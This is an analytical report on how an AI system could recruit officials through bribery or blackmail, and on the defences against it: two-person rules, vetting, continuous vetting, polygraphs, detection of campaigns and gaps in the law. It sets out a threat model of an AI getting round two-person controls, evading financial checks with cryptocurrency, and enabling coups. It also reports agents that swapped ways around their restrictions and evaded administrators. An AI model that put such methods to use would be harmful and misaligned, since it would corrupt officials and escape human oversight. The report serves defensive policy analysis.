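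Now suppose the same people work in 25 fixed pairs, and both members of a pair must agree to the act. The chance that a given pair consists of two recruits is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The chance of at least one such pair among the 25 is 1 − 0.9999²⁵, or about 0.25%. Pairing makes the recruiter about 158 times less likely to succeed, without higher pay or better vetting.

That result depends on the pairs staying fixed and on recruits turning up independently of each other. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

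| Assumed arrangement of the 50 staff | Chance that the recruiter can get the act done |
|---|---|
| Anyone can act alone | 39.5% |
| 25 fixed pairs, both must agree | 0.25% |
| Any two people can form a pair | 8.9% |
| Fixed pairs, but partners in five of them know each other's passwords | 9.7% |
| Fixed pairs, but each recruit has a 20% chance of winning over an honest partner | 9.7% |
| Fixed pairs, but everyone approves a partner's requests unread | 39.5% |

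Employers face a trade-off over how often to change the pairs. Partners who always work together may become friends and cover for each other, so rotation makes it harder for a recruit to win over a partner. But rotation also means that any two recruits will eventually share a shift. If they don't know about each other, neither would dare to suggest anything, but whoever recruited them both can wait for that shift. An AI system that had contacted all 50 staff would be in a good position to do this.

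### How pairs fail

Sharing a password lets one person act under another's name. When Duygu C. went on holiday to Turkey, she gave her cousin her police laptop and login so that he could search the database himself. Nobody monitoring the system could have told from her username that someone else was typing. Similarly, if colleagues in a two-person system gave each other their passwords to save time, one of them could act as both. Staff who share passwords this way are often trying to be helpful.

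An AI system could also break into the second person's account. It would then need to recruit only one official to make the request, which it could approve itself under a colleague's name. AI agents have already entered servers without a password, as the Medicare breach showed, but there is no known case of one combining a break-in with a recruited official. This risk is a reason to trust a physical two-person rule, such as two keys turned on opposite sides of a room, more than two approvals in the same computer system, since hacking an account can't turn the second key.

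Routine approval is probably more common than either. A supervisor who receives 200 requests a day and has never found a bad one will soon stop reading them. An investigator in the Antwerp drugs squad made 94,000 database searches between 2019 and 2023, far more than his colleagues, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian investigator violated professional secrecy with illegal database searches*. The rules required him to justify every search, but the vague term he used was apparently enough for years. A court gave him a suspended sentence for unauthorised searches, breach of confidentiality and voyeurism. It did not find that he had sold anything, but a corrupt officer could have exploited the same weak check.

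Recruits can also help to bring in colleagues, as the Israeli soldier charged in October allegedly did, and this undermines the independence assumption most directly. Colleagues also share pressures that make people recruitable, such as low pay, a hated manager or debts to the same local lender, so what pushes one member of a pair towards a bribe may well push the other too. The table assumes a 20% chance of winning over the partner, and even that makes the recruiter nearly 40 times more likely to succeed.

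Two-person rules also do little to protect information. Requiring a second officer to approve every search of a police database would make it too slow to use. And someone who has read a file for a good reason can repeat its contents to a recruiter without a colleague's approval. Two-person rules work best for acts that are rare, serious and easy for a second person to understand, such as a large payment or a change to a power station's safety settings.

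### Nuclear weapons, the strictest case

The United States' Personnel Reliability Program requires people who work with nuclear weapons to pass a background investigation, a medical review, a check of their service record and an interview before they start. Supervisors, medical staff and colleagues must then keep watching for changes such as heavy drinking, money trouble or a medicine that affects judgement. A commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties immediately, without proof of misconduct. Suspension needn't mean disgrace, so people have some reason to report their own problems.

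The programme works together with a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Both people must be authorised, and each must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or forbidden step by the other. Many weapons also have coded locks, so the people guarding them can't arm them without a code from elsewhere.

An AI system would do badly here on almost every test. It would need several carefully chosen people to act in person at a guarded site, and it would have few ways to check from outside whether they had. Sending more messages would not make up for this. The information those people have is less well protected, since a guard can describe a shift pattern without anyone's help.

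Even this system doesn't guarantee independence. In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests, or had known of the cheating and kept quiet. Misusing a weapon would be far more serious, and nothing suggests that any of them would have done it. But officers in a closely watched group protected each other instead of reporting misconduct, which the second person is supposed to report.

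States can't apply this programme to everyone, because it takes a great deal of doctors' and commanders' time and intrudes on private life in ways that a water engineer or court clerk would reasonably resent. Its less demanding parts are easier to use elsewhere. A bank can insist that the person approving a payment understands it, and a utility can move someone off a sensitive task for a month without treating them as a suspect.

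### Secrets, disruption and lasting control

How many people a recruiter needs depends above all on what the recruiter wants to achieve.

| Aim | Cooperating people inside the state or service | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Usually one | Mark M. and the Dutch police files |
| Cause one disruption or theft | One to a handful, often with outside helpers | Roque and C&M Software |
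| Gain lasting control of a small body | A majority of its members, or its head and those who could overrule them | Peruvian judges bribed by Montesinos |
| Gain lasting control of a government | Dozens in key posts, and many more who obey | Montesinos's network, military coups |

Obtaining information requires recruiting the fewest officials, because no one besides the source has to act. A recruiter who loses a source also keeps everything the source has already supplied.

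A disruption may also need only one insider, but that person can usually help only once. Roque was under arrest three days after the theft. To stop payments again the following week, a recruiter would have needed another employee at C&M, which was by then looking for insiders. Skilled outsiders can reduce the number of insiders needed, as they did at C&M, so disruption is more attractive to an AI system that is good at hacking than to one that is good only at conversation.

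Lasting control is much harder, because people have to keep cooperating. Suppose each recruit has a 2% chance each month of quitting, confessing or getting caught, independently of the others. One recruit then has a 78% chance of lasting a year. Montesinos bribed 17 members of Congress in 2000, and a group that size would have a 1.6% chance of getting through the year without losing anyone. Montesinos could replace people from inside the government, but an outsider would have to recruit replacements by message while the people it had lost were talking to investigators.

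Carrying out a coup takes fewer willing people than running the state afterwards. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so even a coup of that size involves well over a thousand people. Perhaps a dozen commanders know the plan, and most of the others may only be following orders. But the commanders would be the hardest people for an AI system to recruit remotely, and the soldiers may stop obeying once they understand what is happening.

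Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Forethought's main argument is that AI could remove this protection. If a government replaced these people with AI systems loyal to one leader, the leader would no longer need their cooperation. This would require AI far more capable than today's, installed throughout the army and the civil service. Forethought is mostly worried about people who already hold high office.

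The argument also applies to bribery, and on a much smaller scale than a robot army. Suppose a licensing office replaces 100 clerks with an AI system. A recruiter who once had to bribe a clerk for each batch of permits might now bribe the administrator who sets the system's instructions, and get every permit at once. The office would have far fewer people to vet, but one post would hold the power of 100 jobs. Under the tests above, that post would rate as highly exposed unless a second person had to understand and approve each change to the instructions.

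## Vetting and monitoring officials

Vetting means checking a person's background, finances and conduct, both before they start sensitive work and while they do it. It can keep people who would be easy to recruit out of sensitive posts, and it can reveal that someone already in such a post has got into trouble. But vetting only helps if someone acts on the result. The Dutch intelligence service refused Mark M. a security clearance, but the police let him keep access to the database whose contents he sold.

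### How the United States decides on a clearance

US agencies decide security clearances under the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who sets government policy on access to secrets. Investigators collect facts about an applicant, and an adjudicator weighs them under 13 headings. Three of these are most relevant to recruitment.

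When reviewing a person's finances, the adjudicator looks for unpaid debts, gambling and spending beyond their means, because a need for money can make a bribe attractive. The adjudicator also looks for wealth that known income cannot explain, because it may come from bribes or spying.

Vetting for foreign influence considers an official's relatives, friends and business partners abroad if the relationship makes pressure or inducement more likely. It also considers which country is involved and whether the official failed to report a contact when the rules required it.

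Personal conduct includes lying to investigators or on the application form. It also includes secrets that would damage a person's standing if they came out, since a blackmailer could use them to pressure that person.

None of these facts leads to automatic refusal. The adjudicator has to consider how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. Debts caused by a divorce or a medical emergency count less against a person who handled them responsibly, and financial counselling counts in the person's favour. An applicant who owes $30,000 after a divorce and keeps up with repayments may do better than one who hid a $5,000 gambling debt. But if doubt remains, the adjudicator must refuse, even though this means turning away some trustworthy people.

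### Levels of vetting in Britain

In Britain the level of vetting depends on the post. The table shows the main levels in the UK government's *National security vetting* guidance.

| Level | Typical reason for needing it | Credit check | Interview | Longest time between formal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Any access to government assets | No | Not listed | Not listed |
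| Accreditation Check | Unescorted access to secure areas of airports | No | Not listed | 5 years |
| Counter Terrorist Check | Work near public figures or sites at risk of attack | No | If concerns remain | 10 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to SECRET material | Yes | Exceptionally | 10 years |
| Developed Vetting | Regular access to TOP SECRET material | Yes, with a full review of finances | Yes | 7 years |

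Some contractors have shorter review periods, and whoever is responsible for the risk can order an early review. Two enhanced levels add checks for a few specific posts.

Credit checks begin only at the Security Check. The baseline standard covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, so a civil servant about to lose their home because of debt could pass it without anyone learning of the debt. Even at the higher levels, a new problem can go unnoticed for years unless someone reports it. If a debt arises at a random point in a ten-year review cycle, the next formal review is five years away on average.

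### Continuous vetting

The United States used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years. Since 2018 a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 has been replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, in which software checks databases for new information about people who already have access. ODNI (2020), the office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists seven kinds of record:

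- clearance eligibility
- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit reports
- commercial public records.

A new entry can trigger an alert at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most of the government's background investigations. According to the agency's *Continuous Vetting* page, staff first decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators decide whether the person keeps access. The agency may help the person solve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. William Lietzau, then the agency's director, told Stars and Stripes (2021) that a drunk-driving charge would show up the next day.

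Lietzau also said that police arrested a clearance holder with ties to known or suspected terrorists after an alert. According to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*, the agency validated that alert eight years before the person's next scheduled review. This is good evidence that the system can find a problem sooner than a scheduled review would. However, the agency chose the example, and the case apparently did not involve selling secrets.

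By the end of June 2026 the government had enrolled 78% of the workforce it vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). GAO, Congress's auditor, reports that everyone in a national security post was already in the system. But only 54% of staff in "non-sensitive public trust" posts had joined, although the council had aimed to enrol all of them by September 2025. Abuse of these posts could damage confidence in the government but not national security. Low-risk staff are due to start joining by September 2027, and everyone is due to be in the system a year later. The council rates its own progress on managing risk as "Poor".

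DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions, so public trust staff whose agencies have not enrolled them may currently have neither kind of check, unless the agency arranges its own.

Alerts also add to investigators' workload. The number of cases awaiting follow-up on an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. The department classed 92% as low-risk and 2%, or about 10,000, as high-risk. The computer system meant to connect this vetting work was due in 2019, and GAO's *Personnel Vetting*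 (2026) describes it as still unfinished in February.

The software can find only what someone else has recorded, which is its main limit. The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders in the system by October 2021, so Korbein Schultz was presumably enrolled while he was selling Army documents. No public evidence suggests an automated check exposed him.

### Aldrich Ames and the polygraph

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying for Moscow. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in 1989, drove a Jaguar, and said the money came from his wife's family in Colombia. Graves cites a Senate committee's finding that colleagues missed the warning signs, mishandled them or explained them away. Investigators eventually identified him by combining a review of his finances, reports from sources and an inquiry across agencies.

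Each sign had a possible innocent explanation, such as marriage into a wealthy family. Passing a test could make that explanation easier to accept, even though a pass was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses changes in them to infer whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if the government tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council considered this accuracy higher than real screening could achieve.

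| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies as a share of all who fail | Spies among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% | 2 of 8,394 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% | 8 of 9,959 |

On the first setting, investigators would have to find eight spies among the 1,606 people who failed, which is about 200 loyal employees for every spy. The ratio is this high because so few employees are spies, and a low base rate had the same effect on the recruiter's list of willing officials. On the second setting, the test would classify more than 99.5% of people correctly but miss eight of the ten spies.

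The last column helps to explain how Ames could pass twice. Ten in every 10,000 employees are spies before the test, and about eight in 10,000 are among those who pass on the second setting, so a pass is only weak evidence that someone is not a spy. On that setting, a spy would have an 80% chance of passing one test and, if the results were independent, a 64% chance of passing two. Ames's actual chances are unknown.

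The research behind the accuracy estimates was also poor. All 57 studies that the council used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which the person knew exactly what they were lying about. A screening question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" is much vaguer. Trained spies may also be able to control their responses.

The council thought polygraphs were still likely to deter some people or frighten them into confessing. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does. The council advised treating a failed test only as a reason to investigate, and SEAD 4 likewise forbids agencies to penalise someone solely because of an examiner's reading. Congress told the Department of Energy to rework its polygraph programme in light of the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the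 Department of Energy* (2009) still treated whether to continue the screening as an open question.

### Which step each measure interrupts

Good evidence about the other measures is scarce too. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, write that many personnel security practices have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence". They add that most known insiders who betrayed their employers turned against them after joining. This favours checks during employment over vetting at the start, although that vetting may have kept out some people who already had hostile plans.

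**Financial checks** can interrupt a recruitment at two points. An employer who learns about a debt early can help the official before someone else offers to pay it, and a later check may detect the bribe. The Ames case shows that a later check can work, but that it can take a long time when the employee has a plausible story and nobody follows it up. Smaller bribes are harder to detect. An official who uses $20,000 from a recruiter to clear overdue loans will have a better credit report, so a system that looks for missed payments might stop issuing alerts just as the spying begins. The Defense Personnel Security Research Center found that the financial guideline in an earlier version of the rules ranked among the most adequate, but this doesn't show how many recruitments financial checks prevented.

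**Reporting foreign contacts** can stop a recruitment while the relationship is still developing. If an analyst tells a security officer about a new client in Singapore, someone with more experience can check the firm before the client asks for anything secret. The analyst has usually done nothing wrong by then, so has little to lose by reporting. But the measure works only if the analyst thinks the client is worth mentioning. Agencies don't know how many contacts go unreported, so they cannot easily work out how often the rule succeeds.

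**Confidential self-reporting** weakens blackmail by reducing the harm exposure would do. SEAD 4 partly provides for this, since adjudicators should consider whether the person reported the problem voluntarily, told the whole truth and sought help. Someone who corrects a false statement before being confronted also gets credit. But none of this guarantees leniency, and the agency may suspend the person's access while it decides, so an official who is being blackmailed might reasonably want a firmer assurance.

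The US figures on continuous vetting include both alerts about new problems and alerts about problems that the person or someone else had already reported, so agencies learn of some problems before the software finds them. The figures do not show whether any of those reports stopped a recruiter.

**Behavioural monitoring** mostly affects the handling stage, when the recruit has to obtain something. Software can flag an employee who searches for files unrelated to their work, copies far more than colleagues do, or logs in at unusual hours. Mark M. and the Antwerp investigator each made tens of thousands of searches, so the evidence was available for years. Monitoring helps only if a supervisor asks about the flagged activity and can recognise a bad answer. It is much weaker against someone who passes on only what they need to read for their job. It may also fail against someone who knows how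 it works, such as Robert Hanssen, who worked in FBI counterintelligence. Graves notes that a Russian source, not routine monitoring, led to his capture.

**Awareness campaigns** try to stop recruitment at the first contact. Britain's Think Before You Link, run by the National Protective Security Authority, teaches people to check a profile on a professional network before accepting a connection, and to report suspicious ones. This could help someone like James Price, the former ministerial adviser, who received an odd message from a stranger offering work. It is less likely to help against a real headhunter with a false client. The number of people who see a campaign is a poor measure of whether it works. A fairer test would send harmless imitation job offers to trained and untrained staff and compare how many in each group reported them. The government does not appear to have published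 such a test.

### When the recruiter is a digital actor

Rules about foreign influence are written for recruiters connected to a foreign country. SEAD 4 covers contact, by any method, with citizens or residents of a foreign country, and ties to foreign groups and governments. If a foreign state directs an AI system, a message from the system clearly falls within the purpose of these rules, but the official may not know that a state is behind it. If nobody owns the system, it has no nationality, and an official working for it could truthfully deny having any foreign contacts.

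The directive's definition of a foreign intelligence entity covers non-state organisations and individuals as well as foreign governments. It was probably written with terrorist groups in mind, and it is unclear whether it would cover software without an owner.

Other parts of the guidelines do not depend on nationality. Unexplained wealth is a concern whatever its source, and so is lying to investigators. The heading on outside activities covers paid analysis of defence or foreign affairs, even for a domestic organisation. Such analysis is usually the first job a fake consulting firm offers. Agencies could extend this approach by asking officials whether they have ever met a client, whether the client pays in cryptocurrency, and whether the client has asked for information that isn't public. Officials can answer these questions even though they may not know whether the client is foreign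 or human.

Automated checks would also have less to find. An official recruited by message does not have to travel or meet anyone on a watch list, and cryptocurrency sent to a private wallet does not appear on bank statements or credit reports. Such an official might leave no trace in any of the seven kinds of record until they tried to spend the money. An exchange might then report a suspicious transaction, or a new house might appear in public records.

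Monitoring what officials do with their access, and requiring a second person for serious acts, should hold up better because neither depends on knowing who the recruiter is. An official who copies 92 documents for an AI system leaves the same log entries as one who copies them for a foreign intelligence officer.

### People outside the vetting system

Vetting rules mostly apply to people with access to official secrets, and many powerful or useful jobs involve none. SEAD 4 exempts the president, the vice-president, members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and other federal judges appointed by the president. The exemption has a good constitutional reason, since an executive that could vet legislators and judges could also remove those who opposed it. But a legislator with large gambling debts may therefore attend confidential briefings without an adjudicator ever seeing those debts.

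State, local and private-sector staff generally come under the directive only if they need classified information or support a federal agency in a sensitive post. A city's permit clerk, an engineer at a small water company and a phone company employee who can look up customers usually do neither. Their employers may run their own checks. Large US electricity operators, for example, must check the identity and criminal history of staff who can access important control systems, but such a check would not reveal a debt or a suspicious client.

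Vetting varies among contractors. About 948,000 employees of private firms were in the US continuous vetting system in September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled, according to Jamison. They must also submit an updated questionnaire every five years. A contractor who handles no secrets may face neither check, even if they maintain an important system. João Nazareno Roque, whose login was used in the C&M Software theft, was a junior developer.

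Vetting is strictest for people who work with nuclear weapons, which an AI system could hardly gain access to. It is often light for people who handle phone records, shipping container codes or payment software.

Extending continuous vetting to all of them would be a large undertaking. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a jobs board for cleared workers, reports about 1.13 new alerts that need action per 100 enrolled people each quarter. If, say, one million local and utility staff joined and produced alerts at the same rate, investigators would receive about 11,300 more each quarter, and they already struggle with the current number. It would probably be better to start with the few people in each organisation who can do serious harm alone, and to reduce what they can do alone.

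### What vetting costs

Vetting intrudes on the lives of applicants and their families. Britain's Developed Vetting examines a couple's joint finances and may involve interviews with people who know the applicant. American adjudicators can consider sexual behaviour, drinking and mental health. People who want access to secrets can decide whether to accept this, but such vetting would be harder to justify for everyone who works at a water company.

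Vetting files are also valuable to recruiters, as the theft from the Office of Personnel Management showed. Collecting more about officials' weaknesses therefore increases the damage another breach could do. Biometric Update's *Pentagon's background check overhaul drags into second decade* describes a 2024 GAO review which found that the new vetting system and its predecessors lacked some required security and privacy controls. The Pentagon has since acted on 13 recommendations, and auditors were still examining whether the changes worked.

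Some loyal people will lose work because of vetting. The National Research Council warned that agencies relying on a sensitive polygraph setting might stall or sacrifice the careers of many valuable employees to improve their chance of catching one spy. Database alerts can also stall careers, though less visibly. Contractors told DCSA that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. People with relatives abroad also have more to explain than their colleagues, even when they have done nothing wrong.

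Fear of losing a clearance may stop people from seeking help. Under SEAD 4, counselling alone must not count against anyone, and treatment can count in a person's favour. But a hospital stay for a psychological condition can raise a concern, even if it was voluntary. An official with severe depression might therefore avoid the hospital, and one with a gambling problem might hide it. Each would then have a worse problem and a secret, and a recruiter could use both. It is unclear how many people react this way. Agencies could make the rules easier to trust by publishing how many people kept their clearances after reporting a debt or seeking treatment.

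## Detecting a recruitment campaign and punishing those behind it

Vetting examines officials one at a time, so it can miss a recruiter writing to hundreds of them. Counterintelligence officers, who detect and exploit hostile attempts to recruit insiders, can look for the whole campaign. A bigger campaign should be easier to find, because each extra person the recruiter contacts might report it.

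### Why large campaigns are easier to notice

If a recruiter approaches 200 people and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.0035%. With a 1% reporting rate, that chance rises to 13%. These reporting rates are assumed, but 200 approaches is a modest number. The head of MI5 said in 2021 that foreign spies had made more than 10,000 disguised approaches to people in Britain in five years, according to the South China Morning Post. That is about 38 a week, counting only the approaches MI5 knew about.

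Assuming that people decide independently whether to report understates the recruiter's chance of going unreported, because people who receive the same cover story tend to believe it or doubt it together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the story fools everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 10% chance of reporting it. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the chance that nobody reports the campaign is now about 50%.

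Speed also helps the recruiter. At a 5% reporting rate, the first report comes on average with the twentieth approach. A human officer who makes one approach a week would reach that point after about five months, with most of the 200 people on the list not yet contacted. An AI system could write to all of them in an afternoon, before anyone had read the first report. But the request for secrets usually comes later than the first message, so investigators may still have time to warn the other people contacted.

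### Why a report may lead nowhere

An official who receives a strange job offer might tell a manager, call a police fraud line or report the profile as fake to the networking site. The manager may not know where to send the report. The police may file it as a job scam, since scams are far more common than espionage and look much the same at first. The networking site may delete the profile and tell nobody. Even if two reports reach the same office, they may name different people, firms and countries, so nobody thinks to compare them.

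The next table, again based on an assumed 200 approaches, shows how often investigators would have no reports and how often they would lack a second report to compare with the first.

| Chance that each person reports | Share of reports reaching the right office | No usable report | Fewer than two usable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | 0.0035% | 0.04% |
| 5% | One in ten | 37% | 74% |
| 1% | All | 13% | 40% |
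| 1% | One in ten | 82% | 98% |

An awareness campaign that raised reporting from 1% to 5% would achieve much less if nine in ten reports still failed to reach the right office. Giving officials one well-known place to report to, and making the police and companies forward the reports they receive, may matter as much as persuading officials to report.

### How investigators follow up

Names and cover stories are easy to change, but a campaign also needs websites, accounts and money. If two officials received payments from the same source, or two supposed consultancies used the same server, investigators can connect otherwise unrelated reports. US authorities had presumably found such a connection when they seized the web addresses of 13 supposed consultancies in June 2026. Investigators can also use AI to search for evidence. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum (2025), said in *MI5 Security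 Threat Update 2025* that his teams already use it to find a telling phrase among large volumes of suspects' messages.

Investigators can trace a payment back to whoever funded it and look for other people the same source has paid.

Online platforms can see when one new account writes to 200 employees of the same ministry, which no individual official can. They must then choose between closing the account, which protects the people it contacts, and leaving it open so investigators can learn more. Closing accounts may not stop AI agents for long. China's Ministry of State Security described a case from May and June 2026 in which OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki during test tasks and used it to swap answers and ways around their restrictions. When administrators began clearing the pages, some agents warned the others, while some made backup copies or posted new addresses,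 according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The ministry said that the companies involved noticed the abnormal activity within weeks but did not promptly publish the details, and that similar activity appeared on another platform a few months later.

An official who reports an approach can also pretend to accept it. The FBI used this method against Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. In 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of aircraft engines, accepted an invitation to speak at a Chinese university. He met Xu there under a false name Xu was using, and Xu and his colleagues paid his travel costs and a fee. In January 2018 Xu asked for technical information. By then GE was working with the FBI, and the engineer sent him a two-page document that the company had approved. Xu next asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer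 and proposed a meeting in Europe. Police arrested Xu when he arrived in Belgium on 1 April 2018. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022, according to the Justice Department, and he went home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

The engineer was not a state official, but the same method would work with one. However, the FBI needed Xu to travel to Belgium so that police could arrest him, and an AI system cannot be physically arrested. A cooperating official could still find out what the system is seeking, collect its payments and send it misleading documents. Investigators might also hide instructions in a document to make the system reveal information, since AI agents sometimes follow instructions planted by outsiders. The system would lose little by spending time on false recruits, but the money it pays them would be a more serious loss.

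### Bribery law covers the official

Under bribery law, the main question is whether an official took something of value in return for misusing the job. Section 201 of Title 18 of the US Code makes giving and taking a bribe separate offences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bribery Of Public Officials*, the official commits the offence by receiving something of value "in return for being influenced". The wording printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress* covers officials who corruptly accept it "directly or indirectly" and does not specify who must provide it, so an official can be guilty even if there is nobody to charge with paying. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a fine of three times the bribe, or more if the general limit on fines is higher, according to OpenJurist's *18 USC 201*. A court can also ban the official from federal office. A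 lesser offence, in the text published by govinfo, covers rewards given "for or because of" an official act, without any agreement to be influenced.

Section 201 applies to federal officials and others acting for the federal government. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 also covers private employees who are expected to act in good faith or impartially, or who hold a position of trust. A developer like João Nazareno Roque, who sold access to a Brazilian payment system, would probably be covered if he worked in London. Here too, an official can be convicted even if the giver is not, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

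The law on giving bribes has a gap because the offences apply to a "person", and an AI system is not legally a person. If a human told the system to pay the bribe, that human is the giver. But if a company's AI agent bribes a planning officer on its own initiative, the officer has committed a crime, while the company's managers may not have intended one. Britain also has an offence of failing to prevent bribery, for which a company can be liable even if no manager intended a bribe. That offence requires a person associated with the company to have paid the bribe, so its wording may not cover payments by software.

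### Espionage law needs a foreign state

Older espionage law in Britain shows how requiring a link to a state can stop a prosecution. Prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry with spying for China under a law that referred to an "enemy". Courts had interpreted the word to include any state posing an active threat to national security, but government officials stopped short of describing China that way, according to Counsel's *Defending Britain from Beijing*. The case collapsed without that evidence. Both men denied the charges.

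Britain's *National Security Act 2023* replaced "enemy" with a "foreign power condition". Someone meets it if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power and know that they are doing so, or ought to know it from other facts they know. The relationship can be indirect, for example through companies, so a state would probably not escape the Act by putting an AI system between itself and the official. The definition of a foreign power covers heads of state, governments and their agencies, authorities that run a territory, and governing political parties. It does not cover criminal groups or software that nobody owns.

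A person also meets the condition if they intend to benefit a foreign power, and prosecutors need not identify which one. This matters for false-flag recruitment, because an official who sells secrets to an AI system in the belief that it is a Russian officer could meet the condition even if no Russian was involved. An official who thought the buyer was a drug gang would not meet it this way. To prove the main offence of disclosing protected information, prosecutors must also show that the person acted for a purpose they knew, or ought to have known, was harmful to the United Kingdom.

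American law leads to a similar result. The most serious part of the Espionage Act covers delivering, or attempting to deliver, defence secrets to a foreign government or its agents. In 2009 Stewart Nozette, a scientist who had worked on secret US government projects, took cash from an FBI employee he believed to be an Israeli intelligence officer. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage and was sentenced to 13 years, although Israel was not involved. Another part of the Act covers giving defence information to any "person" not entitled to it, even if no foreign government receives it. It is unclear whether knowingly giving it to an AI system would count.

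The table applies these laws to an official who sells secrets to an AI system that has no operator. No court has decided such a case, so the answers are based on the wording of the laws.

| Who the official thinks is paying | Taking a bribe (US or UK) | UK disclosure offence under the 2023 Act | US offence of delivering secrets to a foreign government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state | Probably guilty | Probably guilty, because of the intention | Probably guilty of an attempt |
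| A private client or criminal group | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| An AI system that nobody owns | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The second and third rows assume that the official did not also want a foreign state to benefit, and that the official knew the exchange was corrupt. Someone writing harmless reports for a fake consultancy may not have known that.

Bribery law therefore covers most paid officials whom espionage law would not, but its maximum sentences are shorter than the life imprisonment available under the British disclosure offence. Blackmailed officials are a harder case. An official who hands over files to keep an affair secret has received no money, so a court would have to decide whether the blackmailer's silence counts as an advantage or a thing of value. If it doesn't, and no foreign state is involved, prosecutors would have to rely on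 laws against leaking or mishandling secrets. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 does not require a foreign link, but its maximum sentence is two years. A legislature could close much of the gap by punishing serious disclosures according to the harm they do, whoever receives them.

### People who don't know they are part of a crime

A recruitment campaign may also use a courier, someone to rent an office or a stand-in for a meeting. Krook examines how English criminal law would treat such people if an AI agent hired them. Under the rule on innocent agents, a person who carries out part of a crime without the required knowledge or intent is not guilty, and the law treats whoever used that person as the one who committed it. He cites an old case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders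 of murdering the child.

If an AI agent without an operator takes Saunders's place, the rule traces responsibility to software that no court can convict. The hired person is guilty only if they knew the essential facts of the crime, though deliberately avoiding the truth may count as knowledge. Krook sets out five scenarios with four parties each (the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired person) and finds the party clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations. In ten, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and in the other nine the party is not liable. These counts overstate the gap in liability, because the AI agent accounts for five of the nine and another party may still be liable for the same crime.

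In his conclusion, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired people where a risk is common knowledge, meaning that prosecutors would not have to prove that someone intended harm or was careless. He is more cautious when he discusses hired people in detail, arguing only that they should be liable if they knew about the crime, or that they might come to owe a duty to take reasonable care. For instance, a worker should ask questions before accepting a huge unexplained transfer of money.

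Strict liability would be unfair to many of these people. Workers on RentAHuman could not tell which posters were agents, so even someone who knew the dangers of AI agents could be hired by one without realising it. A courier paid $25 can't investigate every client. Strict liability could also reduce reporting. Someone who realises halfway through a job that it is part of a crime is a valuable witness, but they have good reason to keep quiet if they are already guilty.

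The case for making users strictly liable is stronger, because they choose to run the agent and can limit its money and access. Krook compares them to the keeper of a dangerous animal, who is liable for the harm it does after escaping. But he concedes that the rule would probably still depend on whether the user could have known that the agent was dangerous. It also wouldn't cover a system that has no user. He warns that when the user is unknown, the police may feel pressure to punish the hired person because they can't identify anyone else. Requiring hiring platforms to verify who is paying, and to keep records of the tasks, would put the burden on a company that can check.

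### What deterrence can do to software

Officials and hired helpers have a lot to lose. McCallum (2025) warned people who do jobs for foreign states that they are "disposable", may never get paid and will not feature in a prisoner exchange. He cited six Bulgarians who had worked for Russia and were serving a combined fifty years in prison. Xu, the career intelligence officer, went home in an exchange, so the people who give the orders may face less risk than those who carry them out. A foreign officer who never leaves home may face almost no risk.

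No court can imprison an AI system without an operator, and Krook thinks punishing one would be pointless. He argues that if a court punished a single copy, a user could open a new chat and repeat the crime, while punishing a whole model would affect countless copies that had done nothing wrong. He also compares AI systems to psychopaths, who feel no guilt. This comparison is less convincing, because companies feel no guilt either and fines still influence them. Deterrence only requires that the expected loss change the decision.

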